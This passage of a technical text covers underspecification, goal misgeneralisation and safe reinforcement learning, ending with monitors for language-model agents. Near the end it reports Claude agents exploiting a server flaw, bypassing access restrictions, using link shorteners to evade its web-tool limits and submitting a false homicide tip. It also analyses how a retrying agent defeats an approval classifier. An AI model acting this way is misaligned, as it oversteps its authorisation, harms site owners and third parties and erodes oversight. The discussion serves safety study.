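| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.2 points, so the copies did differ. A copy's ImageNet accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. However, most of the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% was common to all the copies, and the random seed explains only the variation around 19.7%.

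Average accuracy can also hide differences between models. The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. But two copies disagreed on the labels of 51% of its photographs on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. On the ImageNet classes that also appear in ObjectNet, which give a fairer comparison, they disagreed on 24.5%. Some of the remaining increase is due to lower accuracy, since two classifiers that are both wrong can give different wrong labels.

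The effect also occurs in models other than neural networks. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so closely correlated that a builder picks one from each cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by varying those picks. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance on "non-British" participants varied far more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A weak correlation is expected when the scores perform almost equally well on the British participants, and it means that picking the best score for that group tells a builder very little about which score will transfer best.

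In a further test, ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in their results on a type of camera absent from their training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on each familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

A builder can therefore measure underspecification by retraining a group of models, or ensemble, and checking how much they disagree. Any disagreement shows that the pipeline is underspecified, but the amount is only a lower bound, because the builder may not have varied enough between models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small ensemble could closely approximate the amount of disagreement among roughly two million models if the builder varied all the important factors, including the data.

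### Goals that coincide during training

An agent's near-optimal set can contain policies that pursue different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that remained competent in new conditions but pursued the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts without any apparent purpose.

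The formal definition of this distinction compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. Either an agent was pursuing some goal, or a fixed device was following a rule that nobody had optimised for a goal. Averaging over the possible goals gives the trajectory's probability under the first explanation, p_agt(τ), and averaging over the possible devices gives its probability under the second, p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

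Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. It still collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

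In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and they were rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several training seeds. Both "go to the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training data, but this pipeline reliably produced the second, perhaps because it is easier to learn. The retraining test can miss this kind of failure, because if F* contains only the policies the pipeline is likely to return, they may all pursue the wrong goal. Widening F* to every policy with a good training score would include the coin-seeking policy, but it would also make the requirement impossible to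 meet, because a flexible enough network can do anything in situations that never occur in training. The practical solution is to keep the narrower set and test its members against the intended goal as well as against one another.

In other cases the seed does change the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, apparently following colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze, where they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

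The first 100 agents differed only in their random seeds, and most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups included agents that moved through the maze efficiently.

Computers store the colour of each pixel as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could therefore learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green values and earn the full reward either way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on red later chose the yellow gem, since a pure green line has no red in it, while those relying on green chose the green line. To check this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's choice between these lines accounted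 for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour values explain much of the behaviour but not all.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. If a pipeline produces such an agent once in 512 runs, an engineer who trains ten copies has a 2% chance of seeing one. The seed in these experiments set both the network's initial weights and the maze layouts sampled from the training distribution, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the differences between agents.

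The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to pursue one coloured shape and then, in many cases, a second. After the second stage, the agents were still partly drawn to features of the first goal, even when those features no longer had anything to do with the reward. They tended to favour shape over colour, the reverse of the original yellow-gem result, which suggests that neither preference holds for learning agents in general. The study used a single seed for each agent, so it does not show how much these preferences would vary between runs.

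### Similar failures with other causes

Some misleading features are the best predictors in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, some of it perhaps not visible in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use them. Retraining with another seed would produce the same fault. A builder can often distinguish this problem from underspecification by hiding the feature and retraining. A lower held-out score means the data favoured the feature, while an unchanged score means the model can predict equally well without it.

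A wrong reward is a different mistake from learning the wrong goal. CoinRun's reward was correct because the agent received it for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was, and the agent that ran past the coin received nothing. If the designer had instead rewarded reaching the right-hand end, the same agent would have received the full reward in the new levels. Calculating the reward in the new situation therefore distinguishes the two mistakes. The reward is low when the agent has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and high when the reward itself is wrong.

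A user's request to a trained model may also be ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete descriptions of programming tasks and sampled up to 25 answers to each. The answers became less consistent on average, but on a large fraction of the tasks a model chose the same interpretation every time, and the user had no sign that anything was missing. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a request is complete, just as consistent behaviour across random seeds doesn't prove that the training data are complete. An ambiguous request is easier to fix than underspecified training, though, because the user can add a sentence, while the training has already shaped the model.

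Finally, a single language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. This variation occurs within one policy, so averaging over many answers can reveal that policy's probabilities but not the probabilities that training with another seed would have produced.

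### Seed variation in fine-tuned language models

Recent studies of language models find seed effects of very different sizes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated an identical fine-tuning procedure with new seeds. The models always generated the most probable next word fragment, which removed randomness from their answers. The benchmark had 1,000 questions, giving a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A difference of a few points between two training methods could therefore be due to the seed alone.

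Such results concern scores, whereas underspecification in the strict sense means that models score equally but behave differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured both scores and behaviour. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but any two copies gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. These were ordinary held-out questions, so underspecification can affect individual decisions even without a distribution shift. On another task, the standard deviation in accuracy was 18 points. Some of those runs had probably trained badly, and their models would not belong in a near-optimal set.

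Safety behaviour can vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. At a temperature of 0.7, randomness in training and in sampling both contributed to the spread. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals across 150 models. The correlation was 0.984 between copies that differed only in their post-training seed, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well.

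The pretraining seed also mattered in D'Amour and colleagues' older experiments. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. Test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The models' associations between gender and occupation varied much more, and their correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models with stronger associations were hardly any better at the task, so the task did not require these associations.

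A more serious example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, alignment fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two seeds differed significantly from each other. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often the problem would occur.

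Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. Stopping earlier avoided it while keeping 93% of the learned task performance on average, which suggests that the task leaves much of the broader behaviour open. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence against that view. It varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task to look for models that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, and found no strong examples. The findings are compatible because early stopping usually gives up some task performance, so the well-behaved models it produces may lie just outside the near-optimal set.

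### Settling the choice

The simplest remedy is to add training data on which the candidates behave differently. For the cart, this means runs where the lamp is not above the dock. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages helped more. But a small amount of variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

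As with domain randomisation, rare conditions have little influence on an average. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, an agent that always ignores it loses at most 0.2 of an average reward of 10. Minimax-regret training gives such levels more weight. Regret is the difference between the best return possible in a level θ and the return the policy actually achieves, and training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

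min_π max_θ [max_π′ J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ)]

If the coin is out of reach, every policy earns nothing and the regret is zero, so impossible levels do not dominate training as they could if training maximised the worst-case return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than domain randomisation, although they did not always find the minimax regret policy. The method still needs a set of levels that includes some where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour.

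Builders who cannot add such data to training can train several copies and keep the one that does best on a stress test. The gain depends on how much the copies differ. If the 50 ResNet-50 scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best would have been about 25%, which is above the average of 19.7% but far below the 75.9% on clean images. BiT averaged 55.5%, so a different pipeline can matter much more than the choice of seed. D'Amour and colleagues also found that scores on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so the best copy on one test may not be the best on another. The builder also needs fresh data to measure the chosen copy, because its winning score is partly luck. Averaging the copies' predictions avoids the choice but mixes the poor copies with the good ones.

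Another approach is to make the candidates differ on purpose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has a grassy background and every camel stands on sand. One classifier could recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would be perfect in training. DivDis trains a network with two or more output "heads", each of which must label the training photographs correctly. It also uses unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will work, and on these it pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. The objective to minimise is

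Σ loss(f_i) + λ₁ Σ MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ penalty(f_i)

MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers, or how much one reveals about the other. The penalty discourages a head from giving nearly the same answer to everything. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

Making the heads' predictions independent works better than simply making them disagree, because a head that always reverses another's answers is using the same feature. If the unlabelled photographs contain every combination of animal and background equally often, an animal head and a background head agree on half of them, and their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always agree or always disagree have a mutual information of one bit. Once the heads use different features, a person labels a few photographs on which they differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that gets them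 right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. In training, waterbirds appeared only against water backgrounds and landbirds only against land. With 16 labels from the new setting, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and using the same labelling procedure to choose the better model raised this only to 36.0%. The two models, though trained from different seeds, evidently relied on backgrounds in much the same way.

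In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis works best when the misleading feature gives the right answer for half of the unlabelled examples. Other proportions could reduce accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method could reduce it by up to 20 points. Using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement, although in theory more heads should cover more of the near-optimal set.

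Builders can also use their knowledge of the subject to constrain a model. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on when staff had ordered blood tests, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. When they artificially shifted these times, two copies of the model trained with different random seeds changed their decisions, mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary held-out data. We would expect this under underspecification, because a constraint doesn't reduce performance on such data if at least one of the best predictors already satisfies it. The difficulty is knowing which constraints to add, since a model denied one misleading cue may learn to use another. If an engineer hides the green lamp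 from the warehouse cart, for example, the cart may learn to steer by a poster on the wall behind the dock.

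## Unsafe actions: keeping out of dangerous states

A warehouse cart can head for the right dock and still fall down a stairwell on the way. Its reward does little to prevent this, because the cart receives 100 for docking and 0 for everything else, including a fall. Suppose a fast policy docks at step 50 but falls in 1% of runs, while a slower policy docks at step 60 and never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, their expected returns are about 60 and 55, so training favours the fast policy. Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if its return is higher than that of the best policy within the safety limits. In a task without tempting policies, the system could simply maximise its reward.

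The unsafe region, D, consists of state-action pairs because whether a state is safe can depend on the action taken. For example, a cart at the edge of the stairwell is safe if it stays put but not if it drives forward. Each entry into D, or breach of a stated limit, is a constraint violation.

"Safe reinforcement learning" often means more than keeping out of dangerous states. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings in the literature: performing consistently in varied conditions, keeping within constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. They consider an emergency stop mandatory in any real application, but not sufficient for safety.

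### States with no way out

Suppose the cart is driving straight at the stairwell at v = 2 m/s, and its brakes slow it by b = 2 m/s² on a dry floor. Its stopping distance is

v²/2b = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m

When the cart is 0.8 m from the edge with no room to turn, it is still in the aisle but can no longer avoid falling. Full braking only slows it to about 0.9 m/s by the time it goes over, roughly half a second later. An engineer who lists only the stairwell and the final move over the edge as unsafe would find no violation until the cart goes over. Pressing the emergency stop at 0.8 m would also be too late.

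A system that must stay out of D must therefore also avoid every state from which it could no longer stay out. The remaining states form the safe set, W. It is the largest set of states in which the system always has an action that is outside D and certain to lead to a state in W. For a cart driving straight at the stairwell, W contains the states where the distance to the edge, d, is at least v²/(2b). Weaker brakes would make W smaller even if D stayed the same.

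Methods for monitoring ordinary software do not always transfer to machines that learn. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that the usual monitor steps in only when the next event would break a rule, and by then it may be too late.

### Three ways to state the limit

The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, c, to the ordinary six parts and sets a limit, κ (kappa), on the expected total cost of a run:

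max_π E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ κ

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also give a version that discounts the costs. Discounting makes sense for rewards but is questionable for harm. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 100 would count only 37% as much as a fall at the start.

A limit on expected cost suits quantities that add up, such as the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charging station. It suits rare catastrophes badly, because many harmless runs can offset one disaster. Two other forms avoid this. A probability limit restricts how often the total cost may exceed a threshold, η (eta):

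P(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … > η) ≤ ε

An absolute ban applies at every step of every trajectory the policy could produce, so that (s, a) is never in D.

Suppose a scrape against the wall costs 1 and a fall costs 1,000. The table applies each form of limit to three policies.

| Policy | Expected cost at most 0.5 | Chance of a fall at most 1 in 10,000 runs | No falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes the wall in half of runs, never falls | Met (0.5) | Met | Met |
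| Never scrapes, falls once in 2,000 runs | Met (0.5) | Broken | Broken |
| Never scrapes, falls once in 20,000 runs | Met (0.05) | Met | Broken |

The expected-cost limit treats the first two policies as equally acceptable. If the cart makes 200 runs a day, the second will send it down the stairs once every ten days on average. The engineer could raise the cost of a fall, but the result would then depend on how many scrapes the engineer treats as equal to one fall. It is usually better to give falls their own cost function and limit, which the framework allows. If a fall costs 1 and ends the run, its expected cost is the probability of a fall, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

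Probability limits also need a unit of time. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per step allows a fall in about 1% of runs if each run lasts 100 steps.

An absolute ban is the strictest form, but it only makes sense relative to a model of what can happen. If the brakes have even a tiny chance of failing in the model, no policy that drives towards the stairwell can satisfy the ban. No number of test runs can prove that a fall is impossible, so methods that enforce a ban have to calculate with such a model.

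### Penalties adjusted during training

The most common way to solve a constrained Markov decision process is to charge the policy for its costs and adjust the price during training. With G for the return and C for the total cost of a run, the problem becomes

min_{λ≥0} max_π E[G] − λ(E[C] − κ)

where λ (lambda) is the price. Training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ. The builder's program then estimates the average cost and raises λ if it is above the limit or lowers it if it is below.

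Suppose the fast and slow policies from earlier are limited to one fall per 1,000 runs, with each fall counted as 1. The fast policy earns about 5 more than the slow one but falls 0.01 times more per run, so the slow policy becomes preferable once λ passes about 520. If λ starts at 0, training chooses the fast policy, which falls ten times as often as the limit allows. λ therefore rises until training switches to the slow policy. The falls then stop, λ drifts down, and training returns to the fast policy. Xu and colleagues describe research in which such oscillations appeared during training and were damped with a technique from control engineering.

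The best solution here is to use the fast policy in 10% of runs and the slow policy in the rest. This averages exactly one fall per 1,000 runs and gives a slightly higher return than the slow policy alone. If taking more risk increases the return, the best policy under an expected-cost limit will take as much risk as the limit allows.

Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the penalized problem has the same best value as the constrained one. But a neural network only approximates the best policy, and the changing penalty makes it harder to train. The limit applies to an average over runs in the training environment, so a single run can exceed it, as can the policies used before training has finished.

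Some other methods solve for λ using a simplified version of the problem. Others improve the policy while ignoring cost, then move it to the nearest policy that seems to satisfy the limit. Errors in these approximations can still lead to violations, and Xu and colleagues consider some violations during training almost inevitable even with the second kind of method.

### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action against a safety model and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. In Könighofer and colleagues' method, the builder supplies a safety rule and a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. A program treats the problem as a game in which the system chooses an action and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows. The shield permits every action after which the system can still avoid ever breaking the rule.

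To find these actions, the program can work backwards from the danger. It starts with W₀, the set of all states, and repeatedly removes those from which the system cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : for some action a, (s, a) is outside D and every possible next state is in W_k}

The calculation stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite.

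Suppose the cart chooses an action every half second, has speeds of 0, 1 and 2 m/s, and measures distance in quarter metres. Braking for one step slows it from 2 to 1 m/s over 0.75 m, or from 1 m/s to a stop over 0.25 m.

1. The first round removes the states in which even braking would carry the cart over the edge during the next step. These are distances below 0.75 m at 2 m/s and below 0.25 m at 1 m/s.
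2. The second round removes the state 0.75 m from the edge at 2 m/s. Braking there keeps the cart in the aisle for one more step, but it arrives at the edge still moving at 1 m/s, a state that the first round removed.
3. The third round removes nothing. The safe set requires at least 1 m at 2 m/s, 0.25 m at 1 m/s and no distance at all for a stationary cart, which matches v²/2b.

A check that looked only one step ahead would have accepted being 0.75 m from the stairwell at 2 m/s. Holding 2 m/s covers 1 m per step, so the full shield permits it at 2 m from the stairwell but requires braking at 1.75 m.

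A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the options before the policy chooses, while a post-shield overrides the policy's choice if it is unsafe.

Either kind guarantees that the system will never enter D, but only if it starts in the safe set, the shield stays on and receives the true state in time, and the model includes every outcome that can occur. The calculation above would be wrong on a wet floor, for example. And if the distance reading is a tenth of a second old, a cart moving at 2 m/s is 0.2 m closer to the edge than the reading shows. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to delayed observations and used them in driving simulators to prevent collisions with other road users.

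The other limitation is the number of states. A warehouse with 8,000 positions, 36 headings and 9 speeds has about 2.6 million states. Adding one pedestrian, who could be in any of those positions, raises the number to about 21 billion. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system is running. This analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the system can safely wait for the answer, such as when a cart is parked.

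When outcomes are too uncertain for an absolute guarantee, a probabilistic shield calculates each action's probability of keeping to the safety rule. It blocks actions whose probability is below a fixed threshold, or too far below that of the safest action available. A fixed threshold could block every action in a bad enough situation, whereas a relative threshold always allows at least the safest action. One group of researchers wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and applied shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this produced the safest agents then available for those games.

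### Barrier functions

The backward calculation needs a finite list of states, but real distances and speeds vary continuously. For continuous systems in general, no algorithm can always work out a shield that permits every safe action. Engineers can instead choose a barrier function, h, that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its boundary, and then limit how fast it may fall. For the cart, h can be the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

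h = d − v²/2b

The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the rule always holds, h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) at time t, so it never becomes negative.

Let u be the cart's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Because d shrinks at rate v, the rule becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

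When v and b are both 2 and α is 1, at 3 m from the stairwell the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully. A filter carries out the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy brakes at 1.5 m/s² when the cart is 2 m away, the filter changes nothing.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the machine moves, having strong enough brakes and updating the controls often enough. A suitable function can also be hard to find. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a method that uses only affine barrier functions, which have no squared terms. These are easy to compute but overly cautious. For a cart with a top speed of 2 m/s, the least cautious valid function of the form d − kv has k equal to one second, so it requires 2 m of clear floor at top speed, twice the true stopping distance.

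Safety layers similarly find the safe action closest to the policy's choice. One version has a simple formula because it assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. That assumption would not hold for a cart squeezed between a wall and the stairwell. Xu and colleagues report that safety layers have achieved zero violations in some environments. But the layers need precise predictions of the next state, which restricts them to machines with fairly simple dynamics.

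### Safety while learning and safety in use

Some limits apply only to the finished policy. Safe exploration is stricter and requires every policy used during training to meet the limit too. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, because a simulated fall does no damage. But if the cart trained for 100,000 runs in a real building and fell in 1% of them, it would fall 1,000 times during training.

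Trial-and-error learning makes this difficult, because a system that starts with no model of its environment has to try unsafe actions to discover that they are unsafe. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety throughout training is hard to guarantee without some prior knowledge of the system, the constraints and the environment. Shields and barrier functions provide that knowledge as a model. In another approach, engineers design several controllers that remain safe however the system switches between them, and the system learns only when to switch. Engineers can also use existing records to estimate the dangerous zones before training, and add a separate recovery policy that takes over near them. This protection will be weakest against dangers that are rare in the records or missing from them.

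Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield guarantees safety only while it is in use, so training a policy with a shield does not make the policy itself safe. A cart that always trained with a shield might learn to drive at full speed towards the stairwell because the shield would brake for it. If someone removed the shield, the cart would fall. Builders can discourage this reliance on the shield by penalising the policy each time the shield intervenes.

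Enforcing safety during training does not necessarily slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues cite several experiments that suggest enforcement can improve performance when the safety rule and the task favour the same behaviour. The cart is a plausible example, since a run that ends in the stairwell earns no reward.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which ask other software to do things such as send an email or delete a file. Each call is an action, but the state is much harder to define because it includes the conversation, the files on the computer, and remote servers and people that the agent cannot observe. Nobody has a transition function for the internet, so builders cannot work backwards through its states to find the safe ones. They instead write rules and have separate software check each call before it runs.

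In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a set of conditions and an enforcement step. For example, a rule could apply whenever the agent is about to delete a file, test whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user. The conditions take both the current state and the proposed action as inputs, so the rule defines a region of state-action pairs, as with the cart. However, "state" here can only mean what the software records.

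Some sequences of calls are dangerous even though each call is harmless. An agent may read a private calendar and may email a stranger, but an email sent after reading the calendar could reveal what was in it. The state therefore has to include the agent's history. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that works in three steps:

1. It checks the inputs of the proposed call against the tool's stated requirements.
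2. It adds the call to the record of all earlier calls and blocks it if the extended record would break a rule.
3. After the call, it compares the result with what the tool is supposed to produce.

If the result is wrong, the monitor stops the whole run, because its model of the tool can no longer be trusted. This gives the monitor some protection against a faulty safety model, protection that the cart's shield lacked.

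The monitor looks only one call ahead, like the check that would have accepted the cart at 0.75 m. This is enough if the agent can always stop without causing harm, as in many office tasks. But an agent that has deleted the old copy of a database and not yet written the new one can't stop without causing harm. *Soteria* also verifies a plan in advance, but by default the agent may depart from it. A stricter mode for high-stakes work keeps the agent to the plan.

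*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a requirement written in ordinary language must be translated into a symbolic specification before anyone can verify it. In one of its examples, the details of an event must stay hidden from people who are not attending, and any information derived from those details inherits the restriction. Software independent of the agent then enforces the specification. But something still has to label each piece of data as private or trusted while the agent is working, and a wrong label can let a leak through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) likewise qualifies its guarantees. It calls a system "certified" only relative to fixed tests that it assumes give correct answers, or to a limit on average risk under stated statistical assumptions.

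Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which it must learn to check. An explicit constraint might depend on whether a file is outside the project folder, and an implicit one on whether the user would have agreed to a deletion. Implicit constraints are often closer to what people care about.

Builders can avoid some of these judgments by restricting what an agent can access. Anthropic runs its agents in isolated environments, or sandboxes, meant to set "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing the agent does inside it can reveal the password. Restricting access also makes agents less useful, since many tasks require a network connection or access to the rest of the computer.

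### How well automated approval works

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and says that frequent requests lead people to stop paying close attention. The 93% figure alone doesn't show this, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

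Auto mode reduces the number of requests by sorting actions into three tiers. It allows tools that only read or search, along with actions the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which people can review through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the results of earlier calls, where an outsider might have planted instructions.

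A quick first stage leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first stage flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 29%. It could also be higher on new cases, because Anthropic used the same 52 to tune the first stage. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

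In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, the user asked for a proposed code change to be cleaned up but did not mention overwriting the project's history. The same command can therefore be unsafe in one conversation and safe in another, depending on what the user meant.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks the user. If each attempt at a forbidden action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Even so, the miss rate for a single call understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. Anthropic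 does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of incidents involving Claude working as an agent on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-access tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, which Anthropic notified.

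The link-shortening cases show how hard it is to define an unsafe region with a rule about tool calls. A rule that checks the text of an address can treat a shortened link as a different action even though it leads to the same page. The rule would have to check where the link leads, which the software may not be able to determine until it follows the link.

Forms pose a different problem, because the same type of call can be harmless on one page and harmful on another. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody could have listed every sensitive form in advance. A general ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip,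 but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, while the Philadelphia police stressed that such investigations involve real victims and grieving families. The two assessments show that a cost function depends on whose losses are included, and the people affected in this case had no part in setting it.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites without requiring anyone to define which forms are sensitive, but the evaluations can no longer measure how Claude behaves on the live web.

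## Whether the three requirements are really separate

The three requirements are defined over different things, although they can look like descriptions of the same fault because a failure of any one can lead to the same accident. A cart that falls down the stairwell may have met a wet floor, come from an unlucky training seed or had a gap in its shield. Distribution shift concerns a finished policy, which a tester tries in different environments. Underspecification concerns the pipeline, so the tester compares the policies it could return. The requirement on unsafe actions concerns a single step, so the tester checks whether that step lies in the unsafe region.

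### Three carts with one fault each

If the requirements are independent, a cart should be able to fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

Suppose one builder's carts move very slowly on wet floors and dock at step 150 instead of step 50. Their return falls from about 60 to about 22, so they handle the shift badly. But every copy from the pipeline behaves this way, and none goes near the edge.

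Another builder delivers a cart that steers for the dock and works well in every building, even where the green lamp hangs somewhere else. A year later the builder retrains it on the same data with a new seed. The new copy scores just as well in the training building, but at the customer's warehouse it follows the lamp to a blank wall and waits there. The fault is in the pipeline, since the delivered cart worked well and neither copy did anything dangerous. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* points out a similar problem with automated decisions about people, who may get different answers after the model is retrained.

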